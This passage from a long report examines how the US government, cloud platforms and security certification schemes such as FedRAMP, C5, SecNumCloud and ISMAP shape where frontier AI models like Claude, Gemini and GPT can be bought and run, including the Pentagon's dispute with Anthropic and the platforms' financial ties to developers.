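| Using it for commercial customers or for internal work unrelated to Pentagon contracts | Allowed |
| Using it on a civilian agency's contract | Allowed if the agency agrees |

How the exclusion applies to shared tools is less clear. An engineer may use the same coding assistant for a fighter jet and an airliner, and a product may contain code that Claude wrote before March. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over such work. A cautious contractor would keep Claude off any system it uses for defence work, or ask its contracting officer for written guidance. Some companies may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether, and the exclusion would then affect much more business than it legally covers.

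The Pentagon has had trouble replacing Claude. In early March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by about the start of September. But Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system the military was using to select targets in Iran, as McNamee reported for Capital Brief. At the time, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace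 Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should "never again" depend on a single model, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon was looking for other sources to reduce its dependence on Anthropic. In February, it had been in a weak position to threaten a break because it had no substitute ready for classified work.

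### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. The other three large American developers did accept versions of the clause.

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks. The published terms allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. Their limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance rest largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI negotiated an addition that bars the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its safeguards, run the models only in the cloud and involve its own security-cleared staff.

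Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the two companies' terms did differ. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit certain uses even if they were legal, while most of OpenAI's original limits would loosen if the law or Pentagon policy did. The Pentagon considered Anthropic the greater threat to its operations, although OpenAI may have kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had. The monitoring in Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see its results.

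xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, without publishing any exceptions. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. Its contract is said to state that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto a lawful operation. If so, Google could object to a use it disliked but could not forbid it.

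### How civilian agencies buy

Civilian agencies follow purchasing rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to favour American AI and to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by making sure they can take their data elsewhere. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. A large private customer might ask for most of these terms too.

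M-26-04, from December 2025, requires large language models that agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It carries out an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and suppliers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model. A law requiring every chatbot in the country to be ideologically neutral would probably violate the First Amendment, but the government has more freedom to set requirements for what it buys. Developers can limit the effect on other customers by making a separate version for agencies.

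The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, obtained very low prices in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their products for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. The developers presumably hoped that agencies would get used to their models and later pay full price. They may also have wanted the goodwill of an administration that was writing AI policy. Because these deals bring in so little immediate revenue, the government can threaten a developer only with the loss of later sales and goodwill.

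In March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, GSA proposed a contract clause that would bring the Pentagon's demand into civilian purchasing. The draft would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose, and the developer's discretionary policies could not be grounds for the system to refuse a request. It would also allow only American AI systems and make the company that signs the contract responsible for the developer's compliance. A reseller or cloud platform would therefore have to get the developer to agree to terms it never negotiated. GSA invited comments until April 3.

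The ban on refusals would have prevented the CDC's problem, but it could also affect safeguards that most people would want to keep. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, and nearly all such safeguards are "discretionary" in that no law requires them. An agency could instead ask a developer to relax a particular safeguard for a particular job, as the CDC in effect did, which seems better than a general ban on refusals.

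### Is buying power a form of regulatory power?

The Pentagon contract was worth very little to Anthropic compared with its other business. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its reported July 2026 annual revenue rate of $65 billion. The share would have been roughly 2% when Anthropic signed the contract.

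The wider measures threatened far more. According to evidence Anthropic gave Lin's court, the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, but the figure in Lin's ruling is a forecast that assumes the restrictions take full effect, and the court blocked most of them after a month.

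Anthropic also seems to have gained some customers from the dispute. Claude's app went to the top of Apple's US download chart the weekend after the blacklisting. The company's annual revenue rate more than quadrupled in under six months, from the $14 billion it reported in February. Most of this growth probably had little to do with the Pentagon, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. Still, losing the government as a customer does not seem to have done the company serious financial damage.

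The government's ordinary buying power thus looks modest. The government persuaded three developers to accept a clause, but the clause covers only its own use of their models, and a developer that doesn't want the contract can refuse. A regulator's rules, by contrast, bind every seller in the market. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have come much closer to regulation, because a developer that refused the Pentagon's terms would have lost business in markets where the Pentagon buys nothing. The government conceded in court that the ban had no statutory basis.

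After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can't forbid a contractor to use Claude on commercial work, but under the majority's reading it can label a developer a security risk for refusing a term and remove its product from the whole defence supply chain. That threat would be worse for a small developer that depends on defence contracts than it was for Anthropic. It may also discourage companies from speaking out. According to Washington Technology, one person in the contracting industry told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared losing business over their past decisions and public stances rather than for poor work.

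The government's need for the best models limits this power. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use it too.

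## What can a cloud platform grant, withhold or change?

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have done the most damage if the cloud platforms had obeyed it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon. They also supply much of the computing capacity that Claude runs on, and Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If all three had dropped Anthropic to protect their Pentagon contracts, it could have lost much of its computing capacity and about half its sales at the same time. In March 2026 they said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work.

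There appears to be no public case of a large platform using that much power against a major developer. But platforms have cut off customers, and for years Microsoft decided where anyone could buy OpenAI's models.

### Where a platform's power comes from

A developer needs computing capacity to train its models and to answer customers' prompts, and few companies can supply enough of it. When capacity is short, a platform has to choose among the developer, its other customers and its own AI products.

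A platform that runs a catalogue of models also decides where each model is available, how many requests a customer may send and which filters apply. Microsoft, for example, screens prompts and answers by default when customers use OpenAI's models on Azure, and customers who want weaker screening must apply for it. In May 2024, Microsoft changed the service's code of conduct to bar American police departments from using the service for facial recognition.

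The platform usually bills the customer too. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' account of Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus. A billing dispute with either company could therefore delay payments to Anthropic even if its customers were happy.

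A platform usually can't alter the model or waive the developer's usage policy. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock must accept Anthropic's terms as well as AWS's, so AWS can be stricter than Anthropic but can't permit what Anthropic prohibits. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with a suitable licence can retrain them. In 2025 Microsoft released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the Chinese original avoided.

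### How Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI

Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed more computing than it could pay for, and Microsoft wanted to give businesses a reason to choose Azure. By 2023 Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's research, its own products and its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The companies have since revised these terms three times.

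| Date | Who could host or sell OpenAI's models | What Microsoft gave up | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Other clouds could supply new capacity if Microsoft declined to | Its position as sole supplier of computing | First refusal on new capacity; the API stayed exclusive to Azure |
| October 2025 | Any cloud could host products other than the API. The API stayed on Azure, except for US national security customers | First refusal on new capacity | A stake of about 27%, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services |
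| April 2026 | Any cloud, for all products and customers | The exclusive API and the exclusive licence | An end to its own revenue-share payments; OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure |

OpenAI had been building alternatives before the last revision. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 it made AWS the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and said it would use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in return. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the AWS deal but didn't take legal action.

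In return for what it gave up in April, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, put the rate at 20%, the same as before, but with a new cap on the total. If the rate covers all of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft earns something even when a customer buys through Amazon. The payments also no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The companies could easily have disagreed about when that had happened.

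In *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI promises to launch its products first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. The announcement does not specify how long Microsoft's head start lasts, and a few hours would be worth little. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs until 2032, is probably worth more because Microsoft can build them into its own software, such as Copilot, as well as resell them.

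According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news. That was fairly small for the loss of an exclusive product, but Microsoft had been finding alternatives. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

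### Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers and resellers

Anthropic never gave one platform exclusive rights, and it sells Claude through all three large clouds. Each cloud company also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and competes with it. The figures below come mainly from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, and amended in November, to sell shares to the public.

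| Platform | Money invested in Anthropic | Projected stake after the share sale | Least that Anthropic must spend on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 2026 | 14.7% | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $10 billion under a March 2026 agreement, on top of earlier investments | 13.7% | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, pledged in November 2025 | Not disclosed | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |

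*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the spending minimums, and *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Amazon's total investment. Anthropic owes the minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. It can leave early only if the platform seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, except that it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered.

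The stakes give the platforms very little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the platforms hold mainly Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. Amazon and Google also agreed to limit their ownership to 12% and 14.99% respectively, but each can waive its own limit (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports a stake for Amazon of 14.7%. This is above Amazon's limit, so Amazon has presumably waived it, unless shares are counted differently for the two figures.

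The platforms have more influence over money they have promised but not yet paid. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and can defer the part that depends on Anthropic's revenue targets. A developer short of cash would have to take these conditions very seriously, but Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. As of the end of June, it had drawn none of Google's $20 billion.

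Anthropic's reliance on the platforms as sellers has grown quickly, with cloud marketplaces' share of its revenue rising from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on roughly $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, including the platform's cut, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic counted only what it keeps, the marketplaces' share for the first half of 2026 would fall from 48% to about 44%, assuming the same fee.

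Anthropic describes these partnerships as an advantage because the platforms' salespeople reach far more customers than it easily could alone. But it also warns investors that relying on a few partners may create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. Platforms can see its prices and contract terms, which might affect how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude. The concern is reasonable, since a Google salesperson who knows what a customer pays for Claude could offer Gemini for less. However, companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic did not report that any platform had done this.

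The platforms earn much more from selling to Anthropic than from reselling Claude. If the 16-cent fee still applied in the first half of 2026, they collected about $1.25 billion in resale fees. Sean calculates that the three spending minimums average roughly $34 billion a year.

### Google sells its own model on its own cloud

Google needs no other company's permission to run or sell its frontier model, Gemini. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and owns data centres and a large cloud business. No outside platform can withhold the computing capacity Gemini needs, and Google pays no reseller when a customer buys from it directly.

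Google sells Gemini mostly through its own cloud, although Oracle began offering it in 2025 through a connection to Google's platform. A company that has committed its budget to AWS can add Claude to its existing bill but may have to sign a new contract to use Gemini. Google could remove this obstacle by licensing Gemini to Amazon, but then Gemini would no longer be a reason to choose Google Cloud.

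Google also profits when Claude does well. In addition to its spending minimum, Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for capacity on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, with Google among the suppliers. TPU time that goes to Anthropic can't go to Gemini, so Google's managers have to weigh Anthropic's payments against the success of their own model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't face this choice, but both depend on what Google decides.

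### When a platform cuts off a customer

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and, to respect the customer's privacy, had not examined the stored data.

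Microsoft thus enforced its own rules against a government customer without needing the agreement of any developer whose models the unit might have been using. But its privacy promises made the problem hard to notice, and it acted only after journalists described it. The effect was also limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved the data out of Azure soon after the first article and planned to use AWS instead. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

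Amazon and Google may have less freedom to do the same. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Project Nimbus, the companies' joint cloud contract with Israel, forbids them to restrict Israel's use of their services even if that use breaks their normal terms. If the report is right, Amazon and Google gave Israel in 2021 roughly what the Pentagon later demanded from Anthropic.

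AWS acted more drastically in January 2021, when it suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler was offline for about a month, during which a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore its service. A platform's contract normally lets it suspend an account quickly, so the customer has to find another host before a court can settle the dispute.

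Some cut-offs follow government sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Earlier that year the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. Such cases are one reason some governments want sovereign clouds, which limit foreign control over a service.

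None of these customers complained mainly about losing a frontier model, but an AI customer could lose one in the same way. If AWS suspends a company's whole account, the company loses every model in Bedrock, along with any records and software it keeps in the account. It could still buy Claude directly from Anthropic, although it could not have bought Fable 5 that way in June. The model may well be the easiest part to replace, and losing the records is a much bigger problem if the company kept them in only one cloud.

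### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have mostly asked whether investments give the platforms control over developers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the platforms had obtained shares, rights to revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. This makes the investments less risky than they look, because part of the money returns to the investor as sales.

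FTC staff were mainly concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and skilled workers, make it more expensive for the partner developers to change clouds, and give the platforms sensitive technical and business information that competitors don't have. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and two of the five commissioners objected to its speculation about future harm.

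OpenAI has since moved from one cloud to several, so the concern about changing clouds now looks overstated in its case. The concern about information is better supported, because Anthropic now gives investors a similar warning.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that none of the partnerships counted as a merger it could investigate. It found no sign that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic, and Amazon's investment fell below the legal size thresholds. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it. These decisions leave open how much leverage the cloud platforms have, because a supplier can have a great deal of leverage over a company without influencing its management.

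The CMA's later inquiry into cloud services is more relevant to AI customers. In July 2025 the CMA reported that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It recommended an investigation into whether both companies should face special rules. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a similar investigation under the Digital Markets Act into AWS and Azure.

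The EU's Data Act already requires cloud platforms to help customers leave, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for that help. That should make a customer's threat to move more believable, though the customer would still have to pay to rebuild its software for another cloud.

### Do developers still need the platforms more than the platforms need them?

Anthropic's third quarter is the best evidence that computing capacity gives suppliers the stronger bargaining position. The company had well over $100 billion available and still couldn't get enough capacity at its usual prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Largely because of this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations,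 Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic's obligations are also much firmer than its income. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has signed computing and infrastructure commitments of about $895 billion, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. If demand fell, it would probably have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they could ask for almost anything in return.

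But the long contracts restrict the platforms as well. Amazon has promised capacity through 2036, so it can't threaten to withhold it without risking a breach that would let Anthropic leave. It can bargain only over additional capacity. Amazon also needs the contract, since Anthropic's minimum makes up about 19% of the orders that AWS has signed but not yet fulfilled. Withholding capacity would also damage Amazon's own investment in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that an April filing valued Amazon's holdings at roughly $74 billion, based on a company valuation that had since more than doubled.

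The platforms have lost power as resellers. Microsoft once had the only cloud catalogue with OpenAI's models, and now it has one of several. If one platform dropped Claude, customers could get it from the other two or from Anthropic. The developer would still lose more than the platform in a simple dispute over sales. In the worked example in the first section, with a 16% fee instead of 20%, 84% of customers would have to follow the developer before the two sides' losses were equal. That share would be lower if those customers also moved other business off the platform, which is probably what worries a platform most.

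Selling through several clouds has therefore weakened the platforms' control over where customers can buy a model, but has done much less to relieve the shortage of computing. The largest developers benefit most, because a small developer can't expect three platforms to compete for its business and may have to accept exclusive terms, as OpenAI did in 2019.

SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, may have more immediate power over Anthropic than any of the three large clouds. Anthropic has agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is running, more than the average monthly minimum Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set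 up its own data centres. However, it could hardly replace that much capacity in 90 days.

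## Which security approvals decide where a model can run?

US government agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed a FedRAMP security review. Amazon, Google and Microsoft passed it years ago, but if Anthropic builds its own data centres, it won't automatically be able to serve agencies from them. The review covers the buildings, software and staff behind a service, while CAISI separately tests what the model can do. Security bodies therefore seldom keep a model off the market altogether, but they often influence whose computers it runs on.

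### From an agency's data to permission

Suppose a federal agency wants a frontier model to summarise benefit claims.

1. The agency rates its data. A federal standard asks how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made it unavailable. Each answer is low, moderate or high, and the worst of the three sets the level for the whole system. Benefit claims would probably rate moderate. An emergency dispatch tool could rate high even if nothing in it is secret, because an outage might cost lives.
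2. The agency looks for a service approved at that level. FedRAMP used to have three levels matching the ratings. In 2026 it replaced them with four "certification classes", as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Class A is an entry tier, and B, C and D roughly correspond to low, moderate and high.
3. If the service has no approval yet, its provider hires an independent assessor to test it, and FedRAMP reviews the results.
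4. An official at the agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This decision is the "authorisation to operate", and FedRAMP's certification does not replace it. When OpenAI announced its own FedRAMP approval, it noted that use was still "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions" (OpenAI, 2026).
5. The provider keeps monitoring the service. The new rules, mandatory from January 2027, expect providers to update their security evidence automatically as the service changes, according to FedScoop (2026). FedRAMP can publicly mark a service as "in remediation" if the provider has problems to fix.

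The Defense Information Systems Agency runs a further review for the military. Besides IL4 and IL5, its scale includes IL2, for public or less sensitive information, and IL6, for information classified as Secret. IL5 is stricter than IL4 and also covers some national security systems. The scale does not cover Top Secret systems.

Agencies do not always follow these rules. Nine of them reported using unapproved cloud services in early fiscal 2023, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The review can also be weak. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, reported that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High service although its reviewers lacked confidence in the service's security. They also pointed out that companies hire and pay their own assessors.

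### How Fable 5.1 reached government customers

On September 1, 2026, AWS put Fable 5.1 on general sale and offered it through Bedrock in GovCloud, its cloud regions for US government work (AWS, 2026). The GovCloud release was possible because Bedrock there already had FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval. An earlier AWS post, *Accelerating government innovation*, describes the approval as covering Claude and Meta's Llama models "within Amazon Bedrock".

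A model placed in an approved cloud inherits many of that cloud's security controls, such as building locks, staff background checks and encryption of stored data. Assessors have already examined these controls, which stay the same when AWS adds a model. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) notes that software takes less time to approve if it inherits controls in this way. The agency still has to decide which employees may use the model and what data they may give it.

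Anthropic also relies on other companies' approvals for its own government service. On September 9, its head of global public sector, Teresa Carlson, said Fable 5.1 was available on Claude for Government and that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it" (FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026). But Palantir holds the service's authorisation, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*. When the two companies announced the arrangement in 2025, they planned to host Claude on Google Cloud's approved infrastructure (Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir's FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*). If Palantir ended the arrangement, Anthropic would have to find another approved host or obtain its own approval.

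The approval covers a model only on the approved service. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's ordinary business product, is also sold through AWS's marketplace, but Anthropic tells customers that the product has no FedRAMP authorisation. The approval also does not override other parties' conditions. Anthropic's extra rules on retention and access still apply to Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, and IL5 approval is of little use for selling Claude to the Pentagon while the Pentagon excludes it.

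Inheritance favours large cloud providers because they can spread the cost of an approval over many products. Google Cloud had 140 services approved at FedRAMP High when it announced its work with Palantir and Anthropic. A new provider would have to build and document its own secure environment before its first federal sale, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to wait.

### What the 20x reform changed

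FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, aims to make direct approval faster. Providers submit evidence that software can check, instead of long written descriptions of their controls. They also no longer need an agency to sponsor them, which had been a serious obstacle because an agency might want to use a service but not pay for its review. GSA gave AI services priority in the new process.

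GSA (2025) said that authorisations had taken over a year on average and now took about five weeks. The five weeks probably cover only FedRAMP's own part of the process, since FedRAMP (2025) said it had cut "final review time" to under 30 days. Before that review, the provider must prepare the service and have it assessed. Lazarus Alliance, an assessment firm, reports in its *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* that the median assessment in its own sample of 12 took 42 working days, or more than eight weeks.

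Actual approval dates give a better idea of the total time. FedRAMP opened its pilot for the Moderate level on November 18, 2025, and approved the first services on March 6, 2026, 108 days later (FedRAMP, 2026). ChatGPT took longer. FedRAMP put it on the priority list on September 2, 2025, and planned to approve it at the Low level by early November. A six-week government shutdown followed, and FedRAMP's marketplace lists January 9, 2026, as ChatGPT's certification date. OpenAI announced approval at the Moderate level on April 27, almost eight months after ChatGPT joined the list. That is still shorter than the old average, but much longer than five weeks.

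The full version of FedRAMP 20x began accepting applications for Class C on August 31, 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the search company Perplexity received the first certification about two months later.

It is harder to tell whether the reform has reduced costs. Eight providers told GAO they had spent a total of $12.4 million on approvals obtained between 2020 and 2022, an average of $1.55 million each. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, partly because they counted different things. One company's $367,000 estimate covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million estimate included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Sponsoring a provider mostly cost agencies between $69,000 and $400,000.

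There are no comparable official figures for 20x. FedRAMP considered collecting assessment costs, but companies objected that these were private business information, and some commenters warned that providers might falsify them (FedRAMP). It later decided not to request or publish prices. Agencies no longer bear the cost of sponsorship. Providers should save on paperwork too, but they still have to pay an assessor and make their service secure enough.

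The reform has not yet reached the High level. FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Anthropic has applied for its own 20x certification but was still waiting in November. A developer that wants to sell at the High level can use the older approval process, which takes new applications until June 2027, or rely on a company that already has approval. The reform has therefore weakened the large clouds' advantage most at the Moderate level, which accounted for 76% of agencies' authorisations in 2023.

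### Which models are available at each level?

The table lists the main services that offer frontier models to US agencies. It mostly names model families because providers do not always announce which versions a government service offers.

| Level | Models and services |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low (Class B) | Gemini for Government |
| FedRAMP Moderate (Class C) | ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, including GPT-5.5 |
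| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Fable 5.1 on Bedrock and Claude for Government; Claude and Gemini on Google Cloud; OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government cloud |
| IL4 and IL5 | Claude on Bedrock; OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government cloud; Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil |
| IL6 (Secret) | Claude in AWS's Secret region; OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Secret cloud; Gemini on Google's disconnected cloud |
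| Top Secret | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Top Secret cloud; Gemini on Google's disconnected cloud |

A service approved at a higher level can normally handle less sensitive data too, so an agency with moderate-level data could use Fable 5.1 through Bedrock.

The classified entries for Microsoft and Google are based on the companies' 2025 announcements. They show where each company has permission to run models, not how widely agencies use them. The Pentagon had no classified substitute for Claude ready in March 2026, although Microsoft had announced approval for OpenAI's models at every classification level almost a year earlier. After approval, someone still has to install the model, connect it to the right network and persuade officials to use it. Carlson said in September that Anthropic would bring Mythos and Opus to classified environments. Little public information is available about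 which approved service xAI uses to supply Grok for classified work.

### Germany, France and Japan

Other governments have their own cloud security schemes, and a FedRAMP approval does not satisfy them automatically.

| Scheme | Who sets it | Is it binding? | Does it exclude foreign-owned providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's C5 | The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | For federal agencies' use of outside clouds, and for much health data; otherwise voluntary | No |
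| France's SecNumCloud | The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI | Government policy requires it for sensitive state data in commercial clouds; otherwise mostly voluntary | In effect, yes, if non-European owners have too large a stake |
| Japan's ISMAP | The national cybersecurity office, the Digital Agency and two ministries | Government agencies must in principle buy from its list | No |

C5 is a catalogue of security criteria, and an auditor reports on whether a cloud service meets them. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one moment, and a type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period. German law has required healthcare providers and public health insurers to use C5-audited clouds for patient data since July 2024, and a type 2 report has been the norm since July 2025. The cloud provider must disclose where it processes data and which countries' laws apply to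 it. AWS, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports, so a German hospital can use an American cloud if it accepts those disclosures.

ISMAP is more like FedRAMP. An approved auditor examines a service, and the scheme's committee decides whether to add it to a public list that Japanese agencies buy from. The large American clouds are on the list.

SecNumCloud is much stricter about ownership. Since 2022, it has required providers to have their headquarters in the EU. A single non-European shareholder may hold no more than 24% of a provider, and all non-European shareholders together no more than 39%. These rules are meant to stop foreign governments from using their own laws to obtain French data, which encryption and guards alone cannot prevent. AWS cannot meet the rules under its present ownership.

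American technology can still qualify if a French company controls the operator. S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales that runs Google's cloud software, obtained the qualification in December 2025. An American developer selling a frontier model through such a service would have to let the French operator host the weights. Whether a developer will do that depends mainly on how well it thinks the operator can protect the weights.

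### Why developers worry about copies

Anyone who stole a model's weights could use the model without paying, remove its safeguards and ignore any order to switch it off. Developers therefore set security requirements for the places where their models run, as governments do for the places that hold government data.

RAND, an American research institute, sorted these requirements into five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before. The attackers' budgets are rough illustrations of what an attack might cost.

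| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. It also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Each installation on a customer's premises goes against this advice because it adds a copy in a building the developer does not control.

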